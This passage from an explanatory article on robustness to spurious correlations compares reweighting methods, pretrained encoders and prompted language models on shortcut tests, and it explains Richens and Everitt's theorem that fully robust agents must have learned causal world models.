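In Zhou and Zhu's experiments, all three competing methods achieved most of the causal method's improvement in worst-group accuracy on toxic comments, and group DRO beat the causal method on MultiNLI. Most of the available gain on these two datasets seems to come from giving more weight to rare groups, whatever the reason for doing so.

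These reweighting methods can only emphasize counterexamples that the training data contains. If every contradiction had a negation word and no other example did, there would be no group to upweight and no informative mistakes. Edited texts can supply the missing combinations, such as contradictions without negation words.

### Better pretrained models

A better encoder can improve robustness more than a change in the training objective. In Cheng and colleagues' sentiment experiments, replacing BERT with RoBERTa helped more on new datasets than adding the causal method to BERT, and combining the two helped most. In Joshi and He's inference experiments, switching to RoBERTa raised accuracy on MultiNLI by 14 points, while training BERT on edited data raised it by half a point.

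Tu and colleagues found in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) that pretrained models do well on tests of spurious features because they generalize from the few training examples that contradict the shortcut. When those examples were scarce, pretrained models did as badly as models trained from scratch. Pretraining therefore helps models use the counterexamples better but doesn't remove the need for them.

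A large language model that answers from a prompt needn't train on the crowd workers' examples, so it has less opportunity to learn shortcuts from their habits, although its pretraining data may include the dataset. In Feng and colleagues' sentiment tests, GPT-3.5 with a few examples in its prompt beat an ordinarily fine-tuned BART on new datasets. Their causal method beat both, but GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so a specialized causal classifier might not outperform a current model.

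Language models still fail some shortcut tests from 2025 and 2026. A new currency sign lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on price questions by 5 points, and superficial changes to the inputs lowered the accuracy of Srivastava and colleagues' ordinary reward model by about 20 points. The reward model that Demir and colleagues tested was sensitive to the user's race and gender. Both reward models had been fine-tuned on preference data, which gives models another opportunity to learn shortcuts. These models are much smaller than the leading systems of late 2026, so the results don't show how those systems would perform.

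### What a fully robust agent must have learned

In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt prove that a strong enough kind of robustness requires causal knowledge, although ordinary training's good results might suggest otherwise. They consider an agent that observes some variables, makes a decision and receives a payoff. Its decision doesn't affect the other variables that determine the payoff, which is also true of most classifiers. The environment can shift through interventions on any of the variables, or through random mixtures of interventions, and the agent is told which shift has occurred.

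According to the theorem, if the agent chooses optimally under every such shift, its decisions are enough in almost all environments to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the payoff. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the reconstruction is approximate and improves as the agent gets closer to optimal.

The proof infers what the agent knows from when its answer changes. Suppose an agent guesses whether readers will vote a review "helpful", and we want to know p, the probability that they will after someone adds advice to the review. We tell the agent that advice has been added, and that with probability 1 − q someone has also forced the readers to vote "not helpful". Readers then vote "helpful" with probability q·p, so an optimal agent guesses "helpful" only if q·p is above one half. If its answer changes at q = 0.625 as we vary q, then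 p = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. Repeating this with other interventions gives the other probabilities, from which we can recover the graph.

The theorem shows that an agent that is already robust must have learned a causal model, even if it became robust through ordinary training on a huge variety of environments. It doesn't show that imposing a causal structure on a model makes it robust. The theorem also applies only to agents that are robust to every possible intervention. A sentiment classifier that meets only mild shifts can do well with far less knowledge.

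Richens and Everitt also prove a result in the other direction, that an agent with the full causal model and knowledge of what has shifted can choose optimally. A text classifier with an invariance penalty has neither. In the two-website example, the rule based on advice used a genuine cause and still scored only 43% on the second site. An agent that knew the full model and that only 20% of the new reviewers were experienced would predict "not helpful" for reviews without advice and score 65%, without seeing any customer records. It would adapt its predictions to the new site, whereas an invariance penalty is meant to keep the same rule everywhere.
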